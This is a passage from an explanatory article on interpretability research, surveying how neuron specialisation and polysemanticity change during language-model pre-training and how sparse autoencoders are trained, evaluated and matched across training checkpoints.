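All 21 neurons in the Pythia 1B circuit at step 18,000 had been among the 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still among the final 31. Their information went to different places as training progressed.

Attention heads, the units of an attention layer, carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural to the position where the model predicts the verb. At step 2,000 the most important head, in layer 15, scored 49 per cent (the lower of its necessity and sufficiency scores). By the end of training it scored 4 per cent, and a head in layer 13 scored 67 per cent. To find which heads each neuron worked through, Yao and colleagues changed the neuron's activation and measured the effect on the verb, then repeated this while holding one head's input from the neuron fixed. Any effect that disappeared must have passed through that head. Most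 of the top neurons worked through the layer-15 head early in training and through the layer-13 head by the end.

A neuron before layer 13 writes to the residual stream, where both heads can read its output. The route its output takes can therefore change even if the same inputs still make the neuron fire. A researcher who recorded only activations could miss this change.

The set of neurons changed more in the runs with loss spikes. In seed 3, it had 12 neurons at step 50,000 and 30 at the end, with none in common, although the spike had not damaged the model's performance on agreement. Anyone tracking those 12 neurons by index might have concluded that the model had lost the ability, when other neurons had taken it over. In seed 4, where the model lost much of the ability and had to relearn it, only one of 35 neurons remained in the set.

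Agreement is a single task, but neurons also change their importance for whole domains of text. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, measured this in OLMoE. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. OLMoE has 64 experts per layer, each with 1,024 neurons, and uses eight per token. Zhou and colleagues scored the importance of neuron i for a body of text D as

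$$I_i(D) = \|w_i\| \sqrt{\sum_{t \in D} \big(p(t)\, a_i(t)\big)^2},$$

where $a_i(t)$ is the neuron's activation on token t, $p(t)$ is the weight that the router gives its expert, and $w_i$ is the vector of weights through which the neuron writes its output. A neuron is important if it adds a lot to the layer's output on that text.

One study ranked all 65,536 neurons in each layer at 34 pre-training checkpoints, using the same text each time. The median correlation between rankings at neighbouring checkpoints was 0.94, but the average correlation between the first and last checkpoints was 0.337. In a second model, OpenMoE, the correlation between rankings at the first and last of seven checkpoints was 0.450.

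Because the score includes the router's weight, a neuron could drop in the ranking just because its expert received fewer tokens. To test this, Zhou and colleagues selected 240 cases in OLMoE in which at most 5 per cent of the routing had shifted between neighbouring checkpoints but the neuron rankings had a correlation below 0.90. On separate text, 209 of them met both conditions again. In all 240, more of the change came from neurons within the same expert gaining or losing importance than from shifts between experts, so routing cannot be the main explanation, at least in these cases. However, a neuron's importance can change without its meaning changing, because a neuron that kept firing on the same inputs would rise in the ranking if its output weights grew.

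Nakagi, Tada and colleagues (2025), in *Triple Phase Transitions*, ran the same text through successive checkpoints of OLMo-2, a model with about 7 billion parameters, and correlated their activations in a late layer. The activations were similar within each of three periods of training but changed substantially between them, at around 10 billion and 300 billion tokens. This comparison leaves out the output weights, so it gives better evidence that neurons change what they respond to.

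The rankings in OLMoE became much more stable after pre-training. Their average correlation was 0.970 across supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and above 0.996 across each later stage. Tracking neurons by index is therefore much more reliable in fine-tuning than in pre-training.

### Specialisation by domain and task

The important neurons in OLMoE kept changing, but they remained about equally specialised by domain. At each checkpoint, Zhou and colleagues took the top 6.25 per cent of neurons in each layer for several kinds of text, including mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. They then measured how much the sets overlapped between two samples of the same domain and between different domains. At the first checkpoint, the overlap was 70.5 per cent within domains and 20.8 per cent across them. At the last, it was 74.3 and 23.7 per cent. Random sets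 would overlap by about 6 per cent. Over 36 checkpoints, including those from post-training, the gap between within-domain and cross-domain overlap stayed between 48.1 and 51.5 percentage points.

This is consistent with the low correlation between rankings because the researchers reselected the sets at every checkpoint. If every mathematics neuron had swapped roles with a code neuron, the gap would have stayed the same. Such a swap would be a large-scale version of the one between dog and Python in the two-neuron example.

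The specialisation must have formed before the first checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens (about 0.4 per cent of pre-training). OLMoE's checkpoints therefore start too late to show incidental polysemanticity forming, since it should form before then. In OpenMoE, whose first checkpoint was at 200 billion tokens, the gap was smaller but also fairly stable, at 30 to 35 points.

Domain specialisation is too coarse to measure polysemanticity. A neuron that fires on prime numbers and on triangles has two features, but both belong to mathematics. A neuron that fires on numbered lists may have only one, yet it could be important in every domain. When Zhou and colleagues removed the top tenth of neurons for code, all six models they tested scored zero on HumanEval, a programming test, while removing a random tenth lowered their scores by at most 16 points on any task. This shows that the sets matter to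 the finished models, but not how many features each neuron has.

Nakagi and colleagues measured selectivity for tasks instead. They gave OLMo-2 multiple-choice questions and recorded each neuron's activation on the last token of the prompt. They then fitted a linear model to predict this activation from which answer was correct. A neuron's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations on held-out questions. They analyzed 18 to 28 checkpoints of each main model but compared the distribution of neuron scores at only three, after 302 billion, 1,259 billion and 3,896 billion tokens. In the later layers, neurons became steadily better indicators of the right answer on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

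Some neurons scored well on several tests and others on only one. Scores on MMLU and the science test ARC had a correlation of 0.864, but scores on CommonsenseQA had a correlation of only about 0.03 with either. The linear model only has information about which option is correct, not about the subject of the question, so a high score on both MMLU and ARC doesn't show that a neuron is polysemantic. A neuron that signals "the answer is the second option" could do well on both tests with a single feature. Differences in how the tests number or label their options might likewise explain the low correlations with CommonsenseQA. The rise in scores probably reflects the model getting better at answering the questions, and it doesn't measure how many other things make the same neurons fire.

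### A model built to be sparse

Takahashi and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties by changing the model. In every layer except the last two, their TopK models keep only the 64 largest coordinates of the hidden state and set the rest to zero. The coordinates then act much like SAE latents but keep their index throughout training. This let them trace how one coordinate came to represent "work" across checkpoints and find that it kept the same position in the residual stream in every layer.

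Token entropy measures how widely a coordinate's activity spreads over the vocabulary. By this measure, the TopK models are far more specialised than ordinary ones. In models with 24 layers, entropy was between 6 and 7 in the constrained layers and between 9.3 and 9.5 in the first layers of an ordinary model. If these are natural logarithms, a typical coordinate is active on an effective 400 to 1,100 tokens in the TopK model and 11,000 to 13,400 in the ordinary one. Even the lower range is too broad for a detector of one word, although a single broad feature could produce it.

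Falling entropy during training would be hard to interpret in such a model. Training starts with all coordinates active and phases in the constraint over the first 20 per cent of steps. After that, a model with 1,024 coordinates can use each one on only a sixteenth of tokens on average. This alone tends to lower entropy, whether or not the coordinates come to represent single features. Entropy rises sharply in the last two layers, where the constraint does not apply, which suggests that the low values depend on the constraint rather than on training in general.

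The results also concern a different part of the model, the residual stream. Zeroing individual coordinates makes its axes meaningful, and an ordinary transformer has no equivalent operation there. The constraint also affects what the model learns. Takahashi and colleagues describe its effect on performance as small, but accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option science questions, was 31 per cent in the narrower 24-layer TopK model and 56 per cent in its ordinary counterpart. A model that is close to guessing may well have fewer features to represent. These experiments show that training with the constraint can produce more selective units, but they are not evidence that units in ordinary models become more selective without it.

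### One concept in several languages

In BLOOM, a family of multilingual models, neurons come to respond to more and more words while arguably keeping a single meaning. Riemenschneider and Frank machine-translated their English sentence sets for 200 word meanings into other languages. At each of six checkpoints, from step 1,000 to step 400,000, they selected the 500 MLP neurons in BLOOM-560M with the highest average precision for each language and meaning.

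At first, the 500 best neurons for a meaning in one language were mostly different from those in another. By the end of training, an average pair of languages shared about a sixth of them. Two random sets of 500 would share only two or three, because the model has roughly 100,000 MLP neurons. Most of the increase came by step 100,000, and later checkpoints were almost indistinguishable. Sharing was strongest in the middle layers, from about 10 to 17. A model with 7.1 billion parameters showed the same trends.

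The shared neurons also affect what the model writes. Riemenschneider and Frank took the top 500 neurons for a meaning in Spanish text, such as "earthquake", fixed them at their typical values for that meaning, and let the model generate text from an empty prompt. The model wrote mostly in Spanish at step 10,000 and mostly in English at step 400,000, but still about the chosen meaning. The neurons seem to have kept the concept and lost much of the information about the language. The model probably writes in English by default because English is the largest language in BLOOM's training data.

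Whether this is a rise in polysemanticity depends on what counts as a feature. If "earthquake in Spanish" and "earthquake in Chinese" are two features, the shared neurons have become more polysemantic. If the feature is the concept of an earthquake, they still have one feature each, and the model has stopped representing it twice. The second reading seems more natural because the two are related. Token entropy would rise in either case, because the neuron now fires on the word for "earthquake" in several languages. A study that relied on that score could therefore report increasing polysemanticity when the model was merging duplicate features.

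### Rising, falling or neither

The studies of Pythia and OLMo-2 measured how well neurons serve a chosen task, but not what else those neurons do, so their results don't establish that polysemanticity falls during training. Agreement depends on fewer neurons as training proceeds, and late-layer neurons become better indicators of the right answer, but a neuron can become a better detector of one feature while also acquiring another.

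There is no good evidence that polysemanticity rises either. In OLMoE, overlap across domains grew by about three percentage points and overlap within domains by nearly four, but neurons with a single broad feature could account for both increases. On this evidence, neurons in ordinary language models keep changing their roles throughout pre-training, and it is unknown whether polysemanticity rises, falls or stays the same.

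The results also do little to decide between the two explanations of polysemanticity. If it comes from accidents of initialisation, the pairs of features that share a neuron should form early and persist. The continuing changes in OLMoE count against this, but only if changes in importance reflect changes in features. If the cause is crowding, the about 500 neurons that left Pythia 1B's agreement set should have taken on other features as the model learned more. One could test this by recording what those neurons respond to in a large sample of unlabelled text, at step 2,000 and again at the end of training. If they had begun to fire on new and unrelated things, that would support crowding, but if most had stopped firing, that would suggest the model had spare capacity.

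Riemenschneider and Frank's measurements could support a more direct test. Their method scores every neuron on 200 meanings at each checkpoint, but they compared languages within each meaning, not meanings with one another. Counting the unrelated meanings on which a neuron scores well would measure polysemanticity at all six checkpoints without new labels. The negative examples for each meaning come from the other 199, with only about five of the 1,000 sentences from each, so a neuron that responds to two meanings could still score well on both. The threshold for a good score would need more care, because the score expected by chance differs between meanings. The earliest checkpoints would also be hard to interpret. Even before training, some neurons in the first layer score relatively well, because sentences about the same meaning tend to contain the same word.

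## How a sparse autoencoder splits activations, and how finely

Neuron-level scores depend on a chosen list of concepts or a rule for sorting examples into groups, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its own list of directions. Adding up a few of these directions, in the right amounts, nearly reproduces a layer's activations on any token. If the model represents features as directions in superposition, some of the learned directions should match those features, although training only rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction.

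### Encoder, decoder and loss

Much of the current work goes back to *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), although other groups were developing the same idea. *Towards Monosemanticity* studied a transformer with a single layer of 512 MLP neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Let x be the vector of neuron activations on one token. The encoder computes an activation for each latent i, and the decoder uses these to rebuild x:

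$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(w_i \cdot (x - b_d) + b_i\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Here $w_i$ is the latent's encoder weights, $d_i$ is its decoder direction, which has length 1, and $b_i$ and $b_d$ are biases. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the average of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x),$$

while the language model's own weights stay fixed. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other is the L1 penalty, which makes it expensive to use many latents at once.

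The two-neuron layer from the beginning shows what the penalty does. Its activations were (1, 1) for French, (1, 0) for dogs and (0, 1) for Python. Two latents, one along each neuron's axis, can rebuild all three perfectly, but French needs both, with activations that add up to 2. A dictionary with a third latent in the direction (0.71, 0.71) rebuilds French using that latent alone, with an activation of 1.41. Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, but the penalty is lower for the one with a latent for each feature. The encoder can compute these latents with the earlier formulas for recovering the features, apart from a scale factor for French.

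Bricken and colleagues first tried to build language models without superposition by making their activations very sparse, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. To explain why, they consider a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features that never occur together, each predicting a different next token. If the neuron fires on one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly and otherwise guesses among three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even without superposition. An SAE minimises squared error instead, which does not necessarily create this incentive.

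They also chose the SAE over more powerful algorithms for finding sparse directions, partly because those algorithms might recover features that the model can't access. An SAE's encoder is about as simple as an MLP layer, so a later layer can probably extract the same features the encoder does.

### L1 and TopK

The L1 penalty makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths. Suppose a feature is present with strength a and only one latent is active, with activation f. The loss is then (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. The activation is therefore λ/2 too low, and the SAE misses features weaker than λ/2.

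TopK SAEs avoid this by keeping the k largest latent activations on each token and setting the rest to zero. They need no sparsity penalty because the choice of k sets the sparsity directly. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of active latents, whether it is a comma or a technical term.

The choice between an L1 penalty and TopK matters when comparing checkpoints. If a layer's activations double in size between two checkpoints, the squared error quadruples but the L1 penalty only doubles, so the same λ produces a less sparse SAE. The later checkpoint would seem to have more features active per token merely because its activations are larger. Rescaling the activations to the same average length before training the SAE removes this problem. TopK fixes the number of active features per token, so it cannot show whether the model has begun to represent more features at once.

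### Measures of quality

Four numbers usually describe an SAE. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\sum \|x - \bar{x}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation vector. This treats all variation alike, including variation the model ignores. Loss recovered measures what matters to the model, by feeding the reconstruction back into it:

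$$\text{LR} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

If a model's loss rises from 3.0 to 5.0 when the layer's activations are set to zero, but only to 3.2 when they are replaced with the SAE's reconstruction, the SAE recovers 90 per cent of the loss. This measure divides by the increase in loss from zeroing the activations, so it is unreliable early in training, when the layer has learned little and that increase is close to zero.

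The last number is the share of dead latents, which never fire even on a large sample. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset the encoder weights of these latents to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly. If one checkpoint's SAE has far more dead latents than another's, the two dictionaries differ in effective size, so comparing their latents is no longer fair.

None of these numbers measures whether a latent has one meaning. Bricken and colleagues spent considerable time looking for a single satisfactory measure of success and did not find one. They found that more training data made latents seem sharper, and settled on 8 billion activation vectors.

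### From latents back to neurons

A dictionary describes directions, but the original question was about neurons. For an SAE trained on MLP activations, the decoder connects the two. Each decoder direction has one entry per neuron, $d_{ij}$, which gives how much neuron j fires when latent i is active. Because the direction has length 1, its squared entries add up to 1 and can serve as shares. The number of latents that load on neuron j is then

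$$n_j = \#\{\, i : d_{ij}^2 \ge \tau \,\}$$

for some threshold τ. In the two-neuron layer, the French latent has a share of 0.5 on each neuron, the dog latent has all of its share on neuron 1, and the Python latent has all of its share on neuron 2. Each neuron therefore has a count of two, which is correct.

In this example, counting encoder weights would wrongly give each neuron three features instead of two. French text activates both neurons, so the encoder detects dogs by subtracting neuron 2's activation from neuron 1's. The dog latent therefore has an encoder weight on neuron 2, although dogs don't activate that neuron.

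In a layer with 3,072 neurons, even a random direction has a small share on every neuron. Its largest share would typically be about 0.4 per cent, so a threshold of 1 per cent excludes nearly all loadings that arise by chance. But it also excludes real features that spread thinly over hundreds of neurons, so a neuron with a count of zero could still take part in many of them. The fraction of the total share that falls below the threshold is therefore worth reporting alongside the count.

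The number of latents counted for a neuron also depends on the dictionary. If a wider SAE replaces one latent for French with separate latents for French nouns and French verbs, the neuron's count goes up by one although the neuron hasn't changed. Polysemanticity concerns unrelated features, so a researcher has to group related latents before counting, and must again decide which ones are related. Comparisons between checkpoints need the same dictionary width, sparsity and grouping rule.

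The calculation does not work directly for an SAE on the residual stream, because its decoder directions have one entry per coordinate of the stream and none for the neurons. Multiplying a direction by a neuron's input weights gives an estimate of how strongly it would drive that neuron, but a transformer normally rescales the stream before the MLP reads it, and whether the neuron fires depends on everything else in the stream. An SAE on the MLP's output has the same limitation, because the MLP's second matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Many public SAEs are of these two kinds. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a collection for Llama 3.1 8B that covers the residual stream, the MLP outputs and the attention outputs, but not the activations of the MLP neurons. Relating SAE features to neurons may therefore require training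 a new SAE.

### Evidence of finer resolution

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on the activations of 512 neurons, and studied one with 4,096 latents in detail. They argue that its typical latent is interpretable, and that several latents are specific causal units that don't correspond to any single neuron. This is good evidence that directions can be easier to interpret than neurons in a small model.

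Fereidouni and colleagues tested larger models with the overlap measure described earlier. In Gemma-2-2B, the sets of 80 top units for four parts of speech overlapped by about 38 per cent when the units were coordinates of the hidden state, and by about 18 per cent when they were latents of an SAE with 16,000 latents. At 18 per cent, between 18 and 37 of the 80 top latents for each part of speech were shared by all four. An SAE with 65,000 latents had even less overlap on all five datasets.

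Part of the improvement may come from the method. Eighty units are 3.5 per cent of Gemma's 2,304 coordinates but only about 0.1 per cent of 65,000 latents, and selecting a smaller share of units could reduce overlap by itself. The separability score D, which compares a unit's activation distributions under different concepts, avoids this problem because it averages over all units.

| Concepts | Hidden-state coordinates | SAE, 16,000 latents | SAE, 65,000 latents |
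|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News categories | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| DBpedia topics | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

The SAEs score higher everywhere, and the wider one scores highest. But a unit gets a score of 1 if all its activations fall under one concept. A latent that fires on only a handful of tokens could easily get that score by chance, and wide SAEs probably have more such latents.

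Interventions provide evidence independent of these scores. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to remove one concept while leaving the others intact, by reducing each activation according to how likely it was to come from the target concept. For named entities, accuracy on the target type fell by 0.079 more than the average for the other types when they used hidden-state coordinates, and by 0.507 more when they used the wider SAE. The method worked better with SAEs in 38 of their 40 comparisons.

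Switching the latents off completely worked better than switching off coordinates in only 19 of 40 cases. For parts of speech, switching them off did no more damage to the target than to the other concepts in any of the four SAEs. So the SAEs separate concepts more finely than the coordinates do, and a latent's strength often helps to identify the concept, but many latents are still polysemantic.

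### Splitting and absorption

Wider dictionaries also change what counts as a feature. Several more specific latents in a large SAE replace one latent in a smaller one, which researchers call feature splitting. This splitting may have no natural stopping point. Paulo and Belrose (2025) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that a second SAE can break the latents of the first into still more specific parts.

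Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose one latent represents words starting with L and another represents the word "lion". Both should fire on "lion", but the SAE can activate one fewer latent by adding the "starts with L" direction to the decoder direction for "lion". The general latent then doesn't fire on that word. A researcher who read the general latent's top examples would see only words starting with L and call it monosemantic, without learning that it misses some of them.

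Feature absorption could produce false changes during training. If the model learns a strong feature for "lion" between two checkpoints, the later SAE may give it a latent that also encodes the first letter, so the latent for L stops firing on that word. The latent for L would then appear to have narrowed, even though the model still represents the first letter of "lion" as before. Measuring the latent's recall on a labelled set would reveal that it misses "lion", but that requires knowing which feature to test.

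### Different seeds, different latents

The latents an SAE learns depend on its random initial weights. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched the two SAEs' latents one to one to maximise average similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

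SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30 per cent of their latents. SAEs with 32,000 latents on Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent. Training more SAEs continued to produce new latents. With nine seeds on the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared latents are interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it fired. The closest latent in the other SAE was unrelated. A single SAE therefore probably misses many features that another would have found, and the absence of a latent is weak evidence that the model lacks the feature.

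Overlap between seeds fell with more latents or a larger k, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller L1 SAEs had found that seeds shared more than 90 per cent of latents. On Gemma, wider SAEs separated concepts better, so the settings that give finer resolution also seem to make the dictionary less reproducible.

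For training studies, this means that two SAEs can disagree about most latents even when the model has not changed. A difference between checkpoints is evidence of a change in the model only if it exceeds the difference between seeds at one checkpoint. The number of latents per neuron might be more stable than their identity, since two SAEs could split the same activity differently and still give similar counts. Nobody seems to have tested this, but repeating the count with several seeds would be enough to do so.

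### The price of monosemantic latents

One might hope that better training would eventually produce an SAE that is sparse, accurate and monosemantic. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, prove that there are limits. They suppose that the true feature directions $v_\ell$ are known and define the polysemanticity of a dictionary of m latents as

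$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(1 - \max_\ell \cos^2(d_i, v_\ell)\Big).$$

A latent that points exactly along one feature contributes 0, and one that mixes two orthogonal features equally contributes 0.5. The rate is L0, and the distortion is the squared reconstruction error.

They prove in general that a stricter limit on polysemanticity can never lower the best achievable L0 at a given error, or the best achievable error at a given L0. This is a modest result, since the same is true of any added restriction and the increase could be zero. They prove a strictly positive increase only for a toy model, in which features are at right angles and either present or absent, and latents output simple sums of features.

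In that model, each active monosemantic latent removes exactly one unit of error, so

$$\text{error} + L_0 = \text{average number of features present}.$$

If an average token has ten features and the SAE uses eight latents that each write one feature, the error is 2. A latent that writes two features removes two units of error when both are present. When only one is present, it adds error by writing the absent one too, so whether it helps depends on how often the two features occur together.

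Mencattini and colleagues work out a case with three features and two latents. Suppose one latent represents "leash" and the other represents an unrelated feature, leaving none for "dog". Replacing the "leash" latent with one for "dog and leash" lowers the error exactly when leashes appear with dogs more often than without them. The SAE then learns a polysemantic latent because of the text, even if the model represents dogs and leashes separately. They conclude that changing the architecture or the optimiser cannot remove the trade-off. This conclusion holds for their toy model, but how much the trade-off harms real SAEs is unknown.

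When a study uses the same SAE width and k at every checkpoint, the SAE is under more pressure to combine features if the model represents more of them per token later in training. The latents could then become more polysemantic even if the model's own representation did not. Repeating the analysis with a larger k and a wider dictionary would help to show whether the change is in the model or only in the SAE.

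Mencattini and colleagues also used their theorem to test nine common measures of SAE quality. They reasoned that a good measure of polysemanticity should usually improve when the limits on an SAE's L0 and error are loosened. Scores based on language-model explanations moved the wrong way in 89 per cent of comparisons, and no measure clearly passed. But the theorem concerns the least polysemantic SAE possible within given limits, and the SAEs they compared had not been trained to minimise polysemanticity. An SAE with looser limits could therefore be more polysemantic, so failing this test is weak evidence against a measure.

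### Interpretable latents in untrained models

If SAEs recover what a model has learned, they should find much less in a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of the finished models, the same models at step 0, and versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. As a control, they gave the finished models a new random vector each time a token appeared, so no word had a consistent representation.

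To score a latent, a language model explained it from examples, then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens had activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. Explained variance was also often similar between the two versions. In the 70-million-parameter model, the trained version was easier to tell apart from the randomised one, and Bricken and colleagues also found a clear difference in their one-layer model.

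A likely reason is that text is already sparse. Any given word is absent from most positions, and a random network still maps the same word to similar activations, so an SAE can find a latent for that word that a language model can easily explain. Heap and colleagues suggest both this explanation and the possibility that random networks themselves create sparse structure, but don't decide between them.

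Token entropy did distinguish trained models from randomised ones. It rose from layer to layer in trained models, which fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract features. In randomised models it was usually lower and did not rise this way, because most latents responded to one or a few tokens.

The first Pythia checkpoints are at or near step 0, so an SAE trained on them would probably yield thousands of latents with good explanations. Counting interpretable latents over training could therefore make it look as if the model starts with a rich set of features, when most of them only reflect words in the input. The step-0 SAE is the natural baseline, and researchers should report how SAEs from later checkpoints differ from it in both token entropy and explanation scores.

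The neuron count from the decoder would fail differently: in an untrained layer, nearly all counts would be zero, although every neuron responds to a large part of the vocabulary. The directions for different words are roughly random in such a layer, so hardly any latent would have a share of 1 per cent on any neuron. A rise in the count during early training might therefore mean that features are starting to line up with neurons, which is almost the opposite of growing polysemanticity.

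### Are neurons good enough?

These problems matter more if neurons are a workable alternative, and Arora and colleagues argue that researchers have underrated them. They compared how many units it takes to control subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. A good set of units had to be necessary for the model's preference for the correct verb, and sufficient for it when every other unit was held at its average value.

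Much of the apparent advantage of SAEs over neurons arose because earlier work treated the coordinates of the MLP's output as neurons. When Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the MLP, where the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, they needed about 100 times fewer neurons. Estimating each unit's importance more accurately closed the remaining gap with SAEs, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results. Neurons also have no reconstruction error, and studying them at another checkpoint requires no new training.

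Some neurons had a large effect on their own. For most of 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", changing the strength of one neuron in layer 23 could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

This shows that a small set of neurons can control a behaviour, but not that each neuron in the set has one meaning. The comparison also used SAEs trained on the MLP's output, so it does not show how neurons would compare with an SAE trained on the neurons' own activations.

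Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found more mixed results across six tasks and five models. Removing one task's neurons damaged that task much more than removing another task's neurons did, so the sets were task-specific. But different examples of the same task mostly used different neurons. Of the top 10 per cent of neurons for each example, a median of only about 4 per cent recurred in at least half of the examples. Whole attention heads and MLP blocks recurred far more often but were not task-specific.

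The two results are compatible. The top 10 per cent is at least 22,000 neurons, and most of them probably contribute very little, while Arora and colleagues needed only 200 for a task with rigid sentence templates. Li and Subramani also report preliminary evidence that sets of learned latents do no better, so the inconsistency is not a reason to prefer SAEs.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) presents a more direct challenge. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of rebuilding one set of activations, so each latent has input and output weights that can be compared with a neuron's. In 13 public transcoders, a substantial fraction of the active latents in late layers closely matched single neurons from a sparsified version of the MLP. The other latents varied more between training runs and had moved less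 from their random starting weights.

If this also holds for SAEs on MLP activations, the most reproducible part of a dictionary that takes a lot of compute to train may be the part that neurons already provide. The rest could still be useful. A feature spread over many neurons lacks the fixed target that a neuron's axis gives a latent, so it could be real and still come out differently in each run. Shabalin and Piotrowski call for better ways to identify the structure that the model uses outside single neurons.

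Simple methods that use labels, such as probes, are also an alternative to SAEs. Arora and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, one by Kantamneni and colleagues and one by Wu and colleagues, for the claim that supervised methods often outperform sparse dictionaries. That is a good reason to use a probe to test whether a model represents a particular concept at a given checkpoint. But if a researcher tests a neuron only for citations, a probe cannot show that the neuron also responds to Korean text. Finding such unexpected features is the main reason to train an SAE.

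## Training an SAE at each checkpoint and linking the results

Suppose one latent in the SAE for step 10,000 fires on French text, but no latent in the SAE for step 40,000 does. The model may have stopped representing French, or the second SAE may just have learned different latents. Even at a single checkpoint, SAEs with different random starting weights learn partly different latents, and the latents they share appear at different indices. Swapping latents 10 and 500 along with their weights leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so latents can't be matched across SAEs by index.

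Researchers have linked latents across checkpoints in two main ways. Some train each SAE independently and match the latents afterwards. Others start each SAE from the previous one's weights (a warm start) and rely on each latent keeping the same index. Researchers can also skip the linking and compare whole dictionaries, or use one checkpoint's SAE on all the other checkpoints.

### Matching latents after training

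*Sparse Features Through Time*, a four-week course project by Inglis from 2024, was an early attempt to match latents between SAEs for different checkpoints. It used Pythia 70M, and Inglis reported that simpler features appear early in training and more complex ones later.

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, used matching on a larger scale. They trained a separate TopK SAE at each of seven checkpoints, from step 0 to step 143,000, for four layers of the residual stream in Pythia 160M and four in Pythia 410M. To link two neighbouring checkpoints, they ran the same 20,000 tokens through both and correlated the activations of every earlier latent u with those of every later latent v:

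$$r(u,v) = \frac{\sum_s \big(a_u(s)-\bar a_u\big)\big(a_v(s)-\bar a_v\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_s \big(a_u(s)-\bar a_u\big)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_s \big(a_v(s)-\bar a_v\big)^2}},$$

where $a_u(s)$ is the activation of latent u on token s and $\bar a_u$ is its average. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, then found the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. Finally, they discarded every pair with a correlation below 0.5.

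A small invented example shows how the pairing rule affects the results. A and B are latents at the earlier checkpoint, and X and Y are latents at the later one.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.2 |

If a researcher pairs the most similar latents first, A goes with X, which leaves B with Y. The correlation between B and Y is 0.2, below the threshold, so B counts as having died and Y counts as new. The Hungarian algorithm instead pairs A with Y and B with X, because these correlations add up to 1.3 rather than 1.1. Both pairs pass the threshold, so no latent counts as having died or as new, but A is separated from its closest counterpart.

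The threshold determines how much a latent can change and still count as the same one. Suppose the earlier latent fires on the word "firm" and the later one fires only where "firm" means a company. If both are either on or off and fire rarely, their correlation is roughly the square root of the share of the earlier latent's tokens on which the later one still fires. If that share is half, the correlation is 0.71 and the method counts them as the same latent. If it is a fifth, the correlation is 0.45 and the method counts the earlier latent as gone and the later one as new. If a latent splits into two equal halves, both pass the threshold, but one-to-one matching can link only one of them to the original. The other is counted as new, although the model may have learned nothing new.

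Matching can also use the SAEs' weights. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2025) pairs latents from different layers of Gemma 2 by minimising the squared difference between their weights, which requires no input text. This method could fail across checkpoints if latents keep firing on the same tokens while their decoder directions change, and there is evidence that many latents do this.

### Births and the spacing of checkpoints

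In the life-history study, a latent counts as born if it is active at one checkpoint and has no match at the previous one. Stecher and colleagues report that the birth rate per training step fell about 40-fold early in training. They conclude that most of the turnover happens in the first 1,000 steps, which is less than 1 per cent of training.

This figure comes from the published counts of birth events. Each new latent adds one event for every token it fires on, so latents that fire on many tokens dominate the counts. Pythia 160M had 1,288,000 birth events in the first 1,000 steps and 154,000 in the next 9,000. The total fell about eightfold, but the rate per step fell about 75-fold because the second interval is nine times as long. In Pythia 410M, the total fell fivefold and the rate 44-fold.

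Some of these births must be false, because two SAEs trained on the same unchanged model would also each contain latents that the other lacks. The number of false births would not depend on the number of steps between checkpoints. If all births were false and every comparison produced the same number, the rate per step would still fall ninefold. The observed fall is larger, so constant noise alone cannot explain it, but its exact size depends heavily on the choice of checkpoints. A long interval also hides any latent that appeared and vanished within it. The first comparison starts from an untrained model, so some turnover is expected there.

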